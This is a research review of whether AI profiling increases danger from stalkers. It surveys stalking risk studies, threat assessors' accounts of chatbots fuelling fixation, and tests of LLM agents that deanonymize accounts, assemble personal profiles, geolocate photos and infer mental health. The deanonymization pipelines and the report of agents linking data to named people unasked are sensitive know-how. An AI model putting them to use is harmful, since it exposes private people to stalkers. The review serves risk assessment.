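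These tools predict moderately well at best. Studies have supported SAM's ability to predict further stalking or violence. In a review of 241 old cases, offenders rated high risk on the Stalking Risk Profile were more likely to reoffend than those rated low, although assessors agreed only moderately on the ratings. DASH, a shorter police checklist for domestic abuse, did not significantly predict repeat offending or violence. Weekes and Storey found no research on whether DASH's stalking version works.

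The tools therefore support the idea that a victim's circumstances affect the danger, but the offender may not be exploiting them. Isolation, for example, could make someone less safe because nobody is there to help. Assessors record a vulnerability whether or not the offender knows about it. Researchers could separate the two effects by checking whether victim factors predict violence better when the stalker is a former partner, who would usually know about them, than when he is a stranger.

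Fein and Vossekuil advise investigators to ask how well the person of concern knows the target's work and habits, and whether that information is easy to get, as it is for many public officials. They also suggest asking which changes to the target's living arrangements would make an attack harder. Lermen and colleagues' work on deanonymization implies that information about work and habits is becoming easier to get about private people too.

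### What stops an offender

Some would-be assassins gave up on a target because they thought they could not get close enough. Restricting access in this way works for presidents, though the attacker may then choose someone else. Fein and Vossekuil also say that people around a potential attacker can reduce the risk by making clear that violence is unacceptable, and that a prompt response to threats may have deterred many people who never became cases in their study.

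Victims of stalking have fewer reliable protections. *The journey of stalking victims*, a study of victims' experiences, found that stalkers typically carried on after the police told them to stop, and that court orders often failed too. Victims said that offenders responded by becoming more secretive. Treatment can help stalkers who have a treatable illness, such as a delusional disorder that responds to antipsychotic medication. Psychological therapies have also had good results, but researchers have evaluated them only over short periods and with small groups, according to the University of Southampton.

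When the offender will not stop, victims try to get out of reach. Weekes, Storey and Pina (2025), in *Cyberstalking Perpetrators and Their Methods*, a review of 80 studies, report that some change their job or school and some stop using social media. These measures work only while the offender cannot find the victim again. Protection orders and locked doors do not depend on secrecy, so better profiling would weaken hiding more than any other defence.

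### Former partners and strangers

These findings support much of the sceptics' argument that AI profiling would give most attackers little information they don't already have. Meloy and Amman excluded attacks by intimate partners from their study because partners have "extraordinary access" to one another.

As a rough calculation, suppose that half of all stalkers are former partners, and that 45% of them assault the victim, compared with 14% of other stalkers. Former partners would then be responsible for about three quarters of the victims assaulted. If AI doubled the number of assaults by other stalkers, a larger effect than anything in these studies suggests, the total would rise by about a quarter. That increase would still be a great many people, but most of the assaults would have happened without profiling.

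As with the woman in hiding, the argument is weaker because a former partner's knowledge goes out of date. He may not know whom she is seeing now or what a doctor told her last month. Stalkers evidently want to keep up with such things. Weekes, Storey and Pina found that cyberstalkers broke into victims' accounts, tracked their location and contacted their friends and relatives. Some of this is meant to frighten or control the victim, but it is also how an offender would update what he knows.

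These methods also limit what AI can add. A man who can read his former wife's messages learns more from them than from a profile based on public text. AI would help him most after she has changed her accounts, moved, and asked her friends not to talk to him. None of these studies counts how many offenders search for a victim who has moved, or how many fail to find her. Those numbers would be the most useful ones for judging whether AI profiling adds to the danger from former partners.

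Strangers start with almost no information about their targets. Predatory stalkers would benefit most from profiling, because gathering information is much of what they do. They are also few, and Meloy notes that they were the smallest of the five types of stalker in the studies Mullen's team had published by 2002. An intimacy seeker could use a profile to intrude much further into someone's life, which can be terrifying, but would probably not become violent.

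People with a grievance against a professional may know little about their target. A patient who blames a surgeon knows the surgeon's name and workplace, and perhaps nothing else. This group is sizeable. In Mullen's sample, 34% of victims had met the stalker through professional or other work, a larger share than former partners made up. Meloy and Amman's cases suggest that what such offenders know affects where they attack. Six of the nine judges in their study were attacked at work, where a litigant knows to look and where there may be guards. An angry litigant who could easily find a judge's home, or learn that the judge's child was ill, would have more ways to do harm. The sceptics' argument is weak here, because these offenders have a motive but lack the information.

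### What threat assessors have seen of AI

Threat assessors have started to encounter offenders who use AI, but they have discussed it mostly in interviews. Mother Jones (2026) spoke to five leaders in the field in the United States and Canada and reports that high-risk cases involving chatbots are increasing. One leader described half a dozen recent cases, most of which involved possible workplace violence.

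Their main concern was that chatbots encourage people who are already thinking about violence and help them plan it. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, calls this "facilitated fixation". She said that vulnerable people who go to a chatbot for validation can leave within minutes with a plan they could not have made themselves. If she is right, AI affects ideation as well as research, and could make a former partner more dangerous without telling him anything new about his victim.

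The assessors said much less about profiling. In the closest case, an offender got round a ban, used a chatbot to write threatening material quickly, and sent it to chosen victims from at least ten email accounts. There is no sign that the offender used it to find out anything about the victims.

Interviews like these can give early warning of a problem, but they can't measure it. Most of the sources were anonymous and the cases confidential, so nobody else can check them. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million users by then, and as more people use chatbots, more dangerous people will too, whether or not chatbots make them more dangerous. One of the assessors also said that a shooter usually has several motives and influences, and that such cases do not prove the technology can cause violence by itself.

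Published research has mostly dealt with questions other than whether AI profiling could help attackers. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with two trained people at scoring cases on a terrorism risk tool, so it studied the use of AI by assessors, not attackers. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* examines court decisions about people whose delusions involved AI. In January 2026, the stalking researcher Emma Short warned of new dangers from AI and smart devices, in London Metropolitan University's *AI and smart devices creating new stalking dangers authorities can't handle*.

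Weekes, Storey and Pina say that researchers have yet to establish whether existing typologies and risk tools work for online stalking, with or without AI. Almond and colleagues published their study in 2026, but its participants had made their threats by 2020, so, like the stalking surveys, it describes offenders from before ChatGPT existed.

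## How much can AI find out about a particular person?

The attackers with the most to gain from profiling have a motive but little information, like the patient who knows only a surgeon's name and hospital. Researchers have measured how much such a person could learn with a language model, mostly by testing models on volunteers and on people whose identity they already knew. This work began in 2023, when Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from text that never stated them. The blog post about the hook turn in Melbourne is their example. Staab's team supplied the text, but later researchers let agents search for it, which greatly increased what the agents could find.

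### Profiles built from a name and an employer

Chen and colleagues sort the facts a stranger can discover into three tiers. The first is directly searchable facts, which are stated on a page, such as an email address in a staff directory. The second is facts inferred from context, which a single document implies, as the blog post implies Melbourne. The third is facts assembled from many sources, which no single source contains.

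In their example of piecing details together, a student posts under a made-up name. One post shows an email accepting the student's first paper at a security conference, with the personal details covered up. Another praises the food near campus, and the site displays the city it was posted from. That city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of its papers with authors and affiliations, so an agent can work out the student's name.

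In a study by Chen and colleagues, 60 people considered six imagined situations and rated assembled facts as a worse invasion of privacy than inferred ones. But the tiers describe how hard a fact is to find, not how dangerous it is. Even a directly searchable fact, such as Kurt Eichenwald's epilepsy, can be dangerous.

The researchers recruited 30 consenting first authors from a recent computer science conference and gave an agent each person's full name and main affiliation. The agent searched the web, discarded pages about other people, recorded what it found and used the gaps in its record to choose the next search. The researchers then checked every fact by hand. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same task for comparison.

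| Who or what did the profiling | Facts per person | Share correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web access | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and extra reasoning | 9 | 92% | 278 seconds |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 315 seconds |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 1,257 seconds |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 810 seconds |
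| Three doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 1,094 seconds |

GPT-4o had evidently memorized almost nothing about these people, since it got no facts right without the web. With search and extra reasoning, it was as accurate as the agent but found far fewer facts. The agent used the same model, so the extra facts came from the software that kept it searching. (The agent's averages with GPT-4o appear to leave out the 30% of runs in which the model refused.)

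The gap between the agent and the students is smaller than it looks. The students used slightly more pages than the agent, about 15 against 12, but wrote down roughly one fact per page where the agent recorded six. Someone reading an academic's CV, for example, might note the current job and skip the list of prizes. The students also made no mistakes, whereas about five of the agent's 70 facts were wrong.

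For an attacker, the kind of fact matters more than the number of facts. Most of what the agent found would be harmless if a stranger had it. The most exposed categories were accomplishments, such as papers and awards, and digital footprint, meaning links to profiles and public posts. The 60 people in the earlier survey had rated the sensitivity of each kind of information on a seven-point scale, and accomplishments scored 3.1 and digital footprint 4.1. Health and finances both scored 7.0, and the GPT-4o agent found nothing in either category.

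It did find some facts about where people were and whom they were close to, which scored 6.9 and 6.5 respectively. It was 92% accurate overall and 96% accurate on accomplishments, but only 80% accurate on locations and 72.5% on contact details. An attacker who trusted the overall figure would overestimate how reliable the most useful parts of the profile were.

Academics are close to a worst case for exposure. Their universities, publishers and conferences put their names, employers and careers online in standard formats, and academics have little control over this information. Chen and colleagues chose them because they wanted to test the upper limit of what an agent could find and because such records are easier to check.

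However, a second study suggests that people outside academia are not much better protected. An agent running GPT-4.1 spent six minutes on each of 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations and found about 68 facts per person. The volunteers checked the results and confirmed 92% of them. The same model found about 80 correct facts about each academic. People who volunteer for a privacy audit may have more online than most, so the true gap between academics and others could be wider.

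One volunteer's profile shows why the assembled facts worry researchers. The volunteer kept a public account about hobbies, and no single post revealed much. But the agent used the places and times of many posts to infer a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income. The volunteer confirmed all of it. This is one case that the researchers picked out, but the agent found the kind of information that Liam Youens paid Docusearch for, a place and time where a person could predictably be found.

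### Putting a name to an account

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the people behind accounts with made-up names. To check the answers, they needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's comments with a language model and removed names, personal websites and account handles, but kept employers, universities, places and interests. An AI agent then searched the web for each person, which cost one to four dollars per person.

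The agent tried to identify 338 people. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for 86. (These published counts add up to 337, one short.) Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of all 338 people it correctly identified, was 67%. An agent can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is nearly certain, but this lowers its recall because it identifies fewer people.

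Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the attacker. A fraudster working through thousands of accounts can tolerate low recall, because any victims will do. A stalker wants one particular person, so recall is roughly the stalker's chance of success. Low precision endangers bystanders, because an attacker who believes a wrong answer may target someone who didn't write the posts.

The 92% that Chen and colleagues report is a precision figure too. They could not calculate recall, because nobody has a complete list of the public facts about a person.

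Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on three smaller groups.

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 25% |
| Scientists in anonymized interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 27% |

The career discussions were mostly about general software topics, so little distinguished one writer from another once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers. The scientists are the only people in the table who had been promised anonymity. The AI company Anthropic had redacted identifying details from their interviews about using AI at work before publishing them. The agent searched for 33 of the 125 scientists, chosen because they had talked about their past research. The researchers had to judge these matches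 by hand, so the nine correct answers are less certain than those for the other groups.

As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, their test profiles were easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page have no reason to be careful about what else they mention, so even after the link is deleted, their profiles may name a former employer or small home town that a cautious person would have left out. Recall on truly anonymous accounts is therefore probably lower than 67%. The researchers argue that precision should fall less, because an agent that can decline to answer when a match is uncertain should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. But some account holders have no page under their real name, and any name the agent gives for them will be wrong.

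### Starting from a known person

A stalker often has the opposite problem, because he knows who the victim is and wants to find what she writes under another name. Lermen and colleagues tested this separately by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarized what each person had revealed, a similarity search picked the 100 accounts closest to each profile, and further models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it.

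The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, then measured the share of people each method correctly identified. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%, or about one of the 987 people. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, and adding a language model to compare the candidates raised that to 45.1%.

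Every LinkedIn profile in this test had a matching account. A real attacker does not know whether the person he is looking for has one. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the base rate, the share of people who have a matching account. Of those people, the system matches a share T to the right account and a share F to the wrong one. N is the share of people without a matching account whom the system matches to someone else's account.

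Suppose that T is 45%, F is 0.5% and N is 1%. If everyone has an account, precision is 99%. If only one person in 100 has one, the same system's precision drops to 31%, because most of the people it searches for have no account, and even at a rate of 1%, false matches for them outnumber the correct matches.

An attacker can limit false matches by accepting only those the system is most confident about. The researchers tested this on Reddit users by splitting each user's comments into an earlier and a later half, as if they belonged to two accounts. They calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9% of the true matches while keeping 90% of its accepted matches correct. Most people would not be matched, but an attacker with no particular target could still find someone.

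People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' comments about films in a large forum with the same users' comments in smaller ones, using only the films and the opinions about them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. For the woman who wrote about her depression under a made-up name ten years ago, the risk depends a good deal on what else she wrote under that name. If she used the account for only one post, an agent would probably have little information to identify her with.

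### Results from newer models

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models used to get these results. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, and the matching tests used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. They used a language model to help write 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit and linked to a web page. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told the models to identify each interviewee. When they mixed some of the artificial interviews with real ones, human readers could not tell them apart.

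The five best of 15 set-ups each identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor or block their use.

The models often suggested several names for one interview, and in the six best set-ups with web search, only 18% to 45% of the suggestions were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the model had marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker would therefore not need to check every suggestion. This filtering did not work with every model, however. Only 44% of the names that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "high" were correct, compared with 97% of those it marked "very high".

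Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, so they must have memorized something about those people in training. This differs from the results for the 30 computer scientists, perhaps because people who invite questions from all of Reddit tend to be better known. With web search, the models named the right person in more than 88% of the cases where that person appeared in the results. The main obstacle was finding a relevant page, and someone without one would be much harder to identify.

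Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real, anonymized interviews that Anthropic had published and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number is probably higher, since they had no list of the interviewees' names and could count only the matches they could confirm. Even so, the drop from 47% to 3.4% gives some idea of how much a test built around people who publicize themselves overstates the danger to an ordinary professional.

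AI also helps less when the data are already in a table. Netflix once published its customers' film ratings without their names, and researchers showed that they could identify some customers by comparing the ratings with public reviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with AI agents. In the hardest version, which had the fewest ratings, the agents identified 79.2% of the people and an older matching method identified 56.0%. That gain is small compared with the jump from 0.1% to 45.1% on Hacker News, where the evidence was in prose. Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes linked data to a named person when nobody had asked them to.

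### What social media accounts reveal

An attacker may have only a person's username. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the usernames of 1,384 people on X (formerly Twitter) who had reported their age, gender, social class and politics in a 2018 survey. Both models could look at the accounts, and they guessed each trait correctly more than half the time, except for o3 on politics.

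These scores are less impressive than they sound because the researchers compared them with random guessing, even though some answers were far more common than others. The category "adult" ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey was 33, so a program that answered "adult" every time would have been right about most people. Similarly, a program that always answered "woman" would have been right about 55% of them. Scores barely above half would be no better than giving the most common answer every time.

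The researchers also created 48 fake accounts to see which details the models relied on, but X suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models still made guesses about the suspended accounts, and those about gender and politics were about as accurate as with the full accounts. In such cases a model may be repeating a stereotype about a name, and an attacker could not easily distinguish that from an inference based on what the person wrote.

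Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, gave their system much more material. It read the Facebook and LinkedIn pages of 14 cybersecurity professionals, who then checked its output. It recorded 711 facts correctly, got 15 wrong and missed 25, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 97%. It took about eight and a half minutes per person and cost 16 cents. A conventional program that picks out names, places and dates found 73% of the same facts but also produced 4,930 false ones that someone would have to sort through.

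The system also inferred things the participants had not stated, such as where their career was heading, what tone they used when communicating and how careful they were about privacy. Participants rated these inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average. Self-ratings are weak evidence, because people tend to accept general descriptions of themselves, and a security professional will readily agree that he is careful about privacy. In a better test, Casoria and Romano asked each participant to rank four options based on the profile and had the system predict the ranking. It picked the participant's first choice about 52% of the time, twice as often as chance.

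The study had 14 participants, all from the researchers' own network and all with public pages on both sites, so it shows what is possible but is weak evidence about the average user. The OpenAI models it used, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, are also out of date. The price was low partly because the system only had to read two known sites instead of searching the whole web.

### Where a photograph was taken

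People who write little about themselves may still post photographs. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could work out where 525 ordinary outdoor pictures from around the world were taken. The researchers excluded famous landmarks, location data stored in the image file and anything else that directly gave away the place.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per picture |
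|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | 17 cents |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | 12 cents |

Both are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models, so the strongest current models would probably do better. The landscape, climate and building style usually narrowed the search to a region. The models relied mostly on small, distinctive local details to get within a kilometre.

Leaving out landmarks matters because a model can recognize the Eiffel Tower without reasoning about where the picture was taken. *GeoCloak* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from this kind of analysis, cites several studies which argue that pictures of landmarks have inflated the accuracy reported elsewhere. Memorization could still have helped in this test, because all but 46 of the 525 pictures came from existing image collections and the models may have seen some of them in training.

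Placing a picture to within a kilometre identifies a neighbourhood, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. That could be enough for a former partner who knows the victim's habits to find her, though not for a stranger. Shi and colleagues assumed an attacker with one picture and no other information. A man looking for a former partner who has fled knows far more, and he can wait for her or her friends to post again. If each picture had an independent 26% chance of being placed within a kilometre, five pictures would give him a 78% chance of at least one such result, but he would also have to sort through wrong ones.

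However, ordinary pictures are a poor guide to what someone in hiding would post. She may share nothing that shows a street, or only pictures taken indoors, and the test included no indoor pictures.

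## Can AI tell who is medically or psychologically vulnerable?

In Chen and colleagues' study, the agent found about 70 facts per academic but nothing about anyone's health. Knowing someone's employer, commute and family home can help an attacker reach them, but it doesn't reveal an illness or a state of mind.

People may state a condition directly, as in "I have type 1 diabetes", or only hint at it, for example by asking a hotel for a mini-fridge to store medication. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of how much AI assistants reveal about their users, lists both words that name a condition and clues that suggest one. Its clues to pregnancy include asking for pasteurized food, non-alcoholic drinks and easy access to a restroom. But it also lists non-alcoholic drinks as a clue that someone is Muslim, and a seat near a restroom as a clue to irritable bowel syndrome. An AI can find a stated condition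 just by reading, but to infer one from clues, it has to choose between explanations that may all fit.

Research on detecting depression often fails to separate signs of depression from signs that a person has chosen to disclose it. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 92 studies and describes a common practice of building datasets from posts by people who have said online that they are depressed. A model can do well on such data partly by learning how people write once they have decided to be open about their depression, so it may not do as well on people who have not disclosed theirs.

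### What teenagers' private messages revealed

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave language models far more intimate material than a stranger could find online. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviours donated about 2.41 million private Instagram messages and answered eight questionnaires about the past month. The typical archive covered two years and included conversations with 48 people. The teenagers had written less than a third of the messages.

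Ten reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, then predicted each teenager's questionnaire responses. The researchers used only open-weight models, which they could run on their own secure computers, to keep the messages away from AI companies. The models saw only messages from the 30 days the questionnaires asked about. In the best-performing set-up, software first searched those messages for everyday phrasing relevant to each question. For a question about sleep, it might look for someone saying they were still awake at a certain hour.

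The table gives the results for that set-up, averaged over the ten models.

| What the questionnaire measured | Average error, as a share of the scale | Correlation with the teenagers' own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Negative experiences with peers | 8% | 0.27 |
| Discrimination | 13% | 0.31 |
| Communicating about mental health | 18% | 0.38 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 17% | −0.14 |
| Belonging | 24% | 0.05 |
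| Social media disturbing sleep | 26% | 0.05 |
| Problematic internet use | 26% | −0.23 |
| Support from friends and followers | 31% | −0.22 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' scores rose exactly in step with the scores the teenagers reported, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. A negative correlation means that the models tended to give higher scores to teenagers who reported lower ones.

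The three clearly positive correlations are for things that can happen in a message, such as an insult, a slur or a conversation about self-harm. The models did no better than chance, or slightly worse, on the other five questionnaires, which depended more on how the teenager felt about what happened. The highest correlation, 0.38, is still modest, since it means the predictions accounted for only about 14% of the differences between teenagers.

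Average error can make a model look better than it is, because guessing near the average for everyone can keep the error low. The models predicted how much teenagers compared themselves with others with slightly less error than how much they communicated about mental health, yet they could not tell which teenagers compared themselves more. Their predictions varied less than half as much as the real scores. A score that would fit most of a girl's classmates does not help an attacker learn whether she is unusually lonely.

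Ding and colleagues examined 204 samples of the models' written reasoning, half from accurate predictions and half from inaccurate ones, to see where the models went wrong. The models often treated support that friends offered as support the teenager felt, though a teenager may well receive many comforting messages because she is in trouble. One model cited friends who had listened and offered practical help, and predicted a support score of 3.8 for a participant who had reported 0. Another treated affectionate emojis and frequent chat as proof of belonging and gave the top score of 7, when the teenager's own score was 2. A third erred in the other direction, discounting supportive messages and predicting 0 for a participant who had reported 3.2.

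Some models also assumed that a problem was absent if the messages didn't mention it. One found no message linking social media to anxiety, withdrawal or neglect of other activities, so it predicted a problematic use score of 0 for a participant whose actual score was 3.33. Others failed to separate the teenager's disclosures from those of friends. One model counted both and predicted a great deal of communication about mental health, although the participant had reported none.

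The models may have failed partly because they did not see photographs, videos, or any support a teenager received in public comments or on another platform. Larger models would probably also keep better track of who said what. Ding and colleagues argue that no such improvement can reveal a feeling the person never expressed. They are right that this rules out certainty, but an attacker needs only a better guess than he had before, and the models did not provide one on five of the eight questionnaires.

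None of the study's questionnaires measured depression, so the results don't show how well a model could diagnose it. But when the models estimated how much a teenager communicated about mental health, mentions of suicidal thoughts made up 29% of the evidence they cited. Someone who had broken into a teenager's account, as some cyberstalkers do, could use a model to find such messages among thousands of others instead of having to infer the teenager's condition. He would still have to check whether the teenager or a friend had written them.

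### Depression in interviews, chats and calls

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) directly compared disclosure and inference in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They interviewed each of 110 people at a university twice. One interview asked about ten signs of depression, and the answers gave each person a score. The other asked about the person's life, including studies, relationships, health and plans. Several models then estimated the score from each transcript.

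GPT-4 Turbo's estimates from the interview about symptoms had a correlation of 0.90 with the real scores. These estimates required little inference, because the participants had just answered the questions that produced the score. The correlation fell to 0.57 with the life-history interview. Performance on individual symptoms dropped much more, with precision falling from 90% to 37% and recall from 88% to 40%. The estimates from the life-history interview therefore gave some indication of how depressed a person was but were usually wrong about which symptoms they had.

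A correlation of 0.57 is still high for psychology, where Li and colleagues regard anything above 0.30 as strong when two different methods measure the same thing. The life-history transcripts also predicted scores on a separate depression questionnaire about as well as the symptom transcripts did (0.55 and 0.53). However, the life-history interviewer had asked about sleep, eating and mental health, so these transcripts contained some disclosures too. Predicting depression from an ordinary person's public posts is harder. In a 2015 study that Li and colleagues cite, software's predictions from 348 people's Facebook updates had a correlation of 0.37 with their depression scores. Large language models, which came later, might do better.

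Depression can be hard to identify even from chatbot histories, which are much more private than Facebook updates. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the histories of 766 people, 195 of whom had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Those 195 had more conversations about mental health than the others (5.7% against 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more late at night. The best classifier found only 49% of the people with symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34% had symptoms, compared with about 25% if people were picked at random.

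That result probably understates what is possible, because the classifier counted types of words, such as pronouns and expressions of anxiety, without analyzing what the text meant. If a user told ChatGPT about a diagnosis, the word counts might barely change, but a language model given the chat history would detect the diagnosis.

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, got much better results from phone calls. They used 2,007 recorded calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers, in which the case managers asked a standard set of questions about depression. The researchers removed that part of each call and had software estimate the member's score on those questions from the words and the sound of the voice in the rest of the call. If you picked one member above a given level of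 depression and one below it, the software would rank them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the ChatGPT histories and 50% for guessing.

The comparison group was other members on similar calls, which is more realistic than comparing patients with healthy volunteers. But the average member scored just above the threshold for moderate depression, and many of the case managers were mental health professionals. Members presumably also talked about how they felt during the rest of the call, so the software may have been detecting disclosures that the researchers had no reason to remove.

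### What people tell a chatbot

An attacker might learn a good deal about someone from a single chatbot conversation. To measure how much, researchers need conversations by people whose private facts they already know. Real ones would be extremely sensitive, so Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) created artificial ones for *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took 240 profiles from a national US health survey and had Claude play each person in a conversation with a supportive chatbot. They told Claude to keep personal information private by default. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the person.

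It found evidence for about nine of the 21 facts per conversation. For those facts, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 94.3%. Counting all three guesses, it recovered at least one of six sensitive mental health facts in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45% of them. People in serious distress revealed no more about themselves than people in mild distress.

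These numbers are probably too high for real users. Wang and colleagues compared the artificial conversations with transcripts of real counselling and found almost the same number of facts, but of different kinds. The severity of a person's depression came up in 86% of the artificial conversations and 27% of the real ones. A model told to play someone having a difficult time tends to talk about symptoms, while real people reveal more about their age, sex and education. A recovered fact also may not be a vulnerability, since the researchers counted correct guesses that someone was *not* receiving counselling.

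The study doesn't fully separate disclosure from inference, because it counts a fact as disclosed whenever GPT-5.4 found enough evidence to guess. Comparing accuracy across facts still helps to distinguish the two. The first guess was right 95% of the time about mental health conditions, which people tend to name. It was right only 40% of the time about how often the person got social or emotional support, which the models also misjudged in the teenagers' messages. Physical illness hardly came up, and GPT-5.4 guessed about it in just one conversation.

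### Personality

A manipulator might want to know whether a target is anxious or trusting, though these are personality traits, not illnesses. In the most favourable study, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models rated people's personalities from what they had said in video diaries or while speaking their thoughts aloud. The models' ratings agreed with people's ratings of themselves about as well as ratings by friends and relatives usually do, or better, and the average of all seven models agreed best. The models' ratings also helped predict mental health outcomes.

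*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about a study with data on just over 160 people, suggests that AI may understand you better than your family does. Further down, it acknowledges that the researchers did not test the models against friends or family, but used typical figures from earlier research for that comparison. The study had no separate comparison group because the researchers compared the AI's rating of each person with that person's self-rating.

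Other researchers have had much less success. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) gave three models transcripts of real interviews and found almost no correlation between their predictions and people's answers to individual questions on a short personality questionnaire. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models performed worst without training for the task, although Wright's team got good results from models without it. The difference may be partly due to the material. People probably reveal more when they speak freely about whatever is on their mind than when they answer an interviewer, but few attackers will have a recording of their target speaking that way. Short questionnaires are also a rough measure of personality, which may have weakened the correlations.

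### Voices, faces and shopping

Some illnesses affect how people sound or move. In *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026) trained software to detect depression from the sound of voice messages, ignoring the words. They tested it on 33 outpatients with major depression and 41 volunteers with no mental disorder. The best of seven models correctly classified 92% of the women's recordings (33 of 36) and 80% of the men's.

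Everyone in the test recorded the same two kinds of message, so the software could not identify patients just by their choice of topic. But the researchers made the two groups as different as they could by excluding smokers, people with a recent cold and volunteers with any other mental disorder. Among ordinary callers, the software would also have to distinguish depression from tiredness, grief and a sore throat, which the researchers did not test.

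The same problem arises with physical illness. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* describes a tool called PARK, which looks for signs of Parkinson's disease while a person smiles, taps their fingers and reads a sentence in front of a webcam. It caught 83% to 87% of people with the disease and wrongly flagged 22% to 29% of those without it. According to *Remote AI Screening for Parkinson's Disease*, an earlier account of the same work, 188 of the 389 people tested had Parkinson's. The participants also cooperated by doing the tasks, whereas an attacker would usually have only existing video, and the study didn't test the tool on such video.

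Shopping records can contain clues to an illness before the shopper knows about it. A British study of loyalty card records suggested that women may buy more medicine for pain and indigestion eight or nine months before a diagnosis of ovarian cancer. *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)* describes a larger study that will compare 1,450 people who have had one of ten cancers with 1,450 who have not, but it has no results yet. Even if the pattern holds up, most people who buy indigestion medicine don't have cancer.

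Most attackers also can't get records like these, but companies and their staff can. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to infer bank customers' attributes from their purchases, and acknowledges that this resembles an attribute-inference attack on the same records.

A phone holds a more varied record. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a language model drew conclusions about people from data on their phones, and 8.5% of these concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. One participant rated as accurate a conclusion that the user "or someone close to" them had a child with a genetic condition. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions were similarly vague about whom they described. This might not matter to a fraudster selling a miracle cure, since a sick child's parents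 and grandparents could all be willing to pay for one.

### One person or a crowd

In most of these studies, between a quarter and a half of the people had the condition. Most conditions are far rarer in the general population, so a smaller share of the people AI flagged there would have the condition. Precision falls in the same way when matching accounts to people if true matches are rare.

The table shows what would happen if someone screened 10,000 people with a hypothetical test. The test correctly flags 90% of people who have a condition and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't, which would make it better than most of the systems described here.

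| | 1 in 100 has the condition | 1 in 5 has the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Precision | 15% | 82% |

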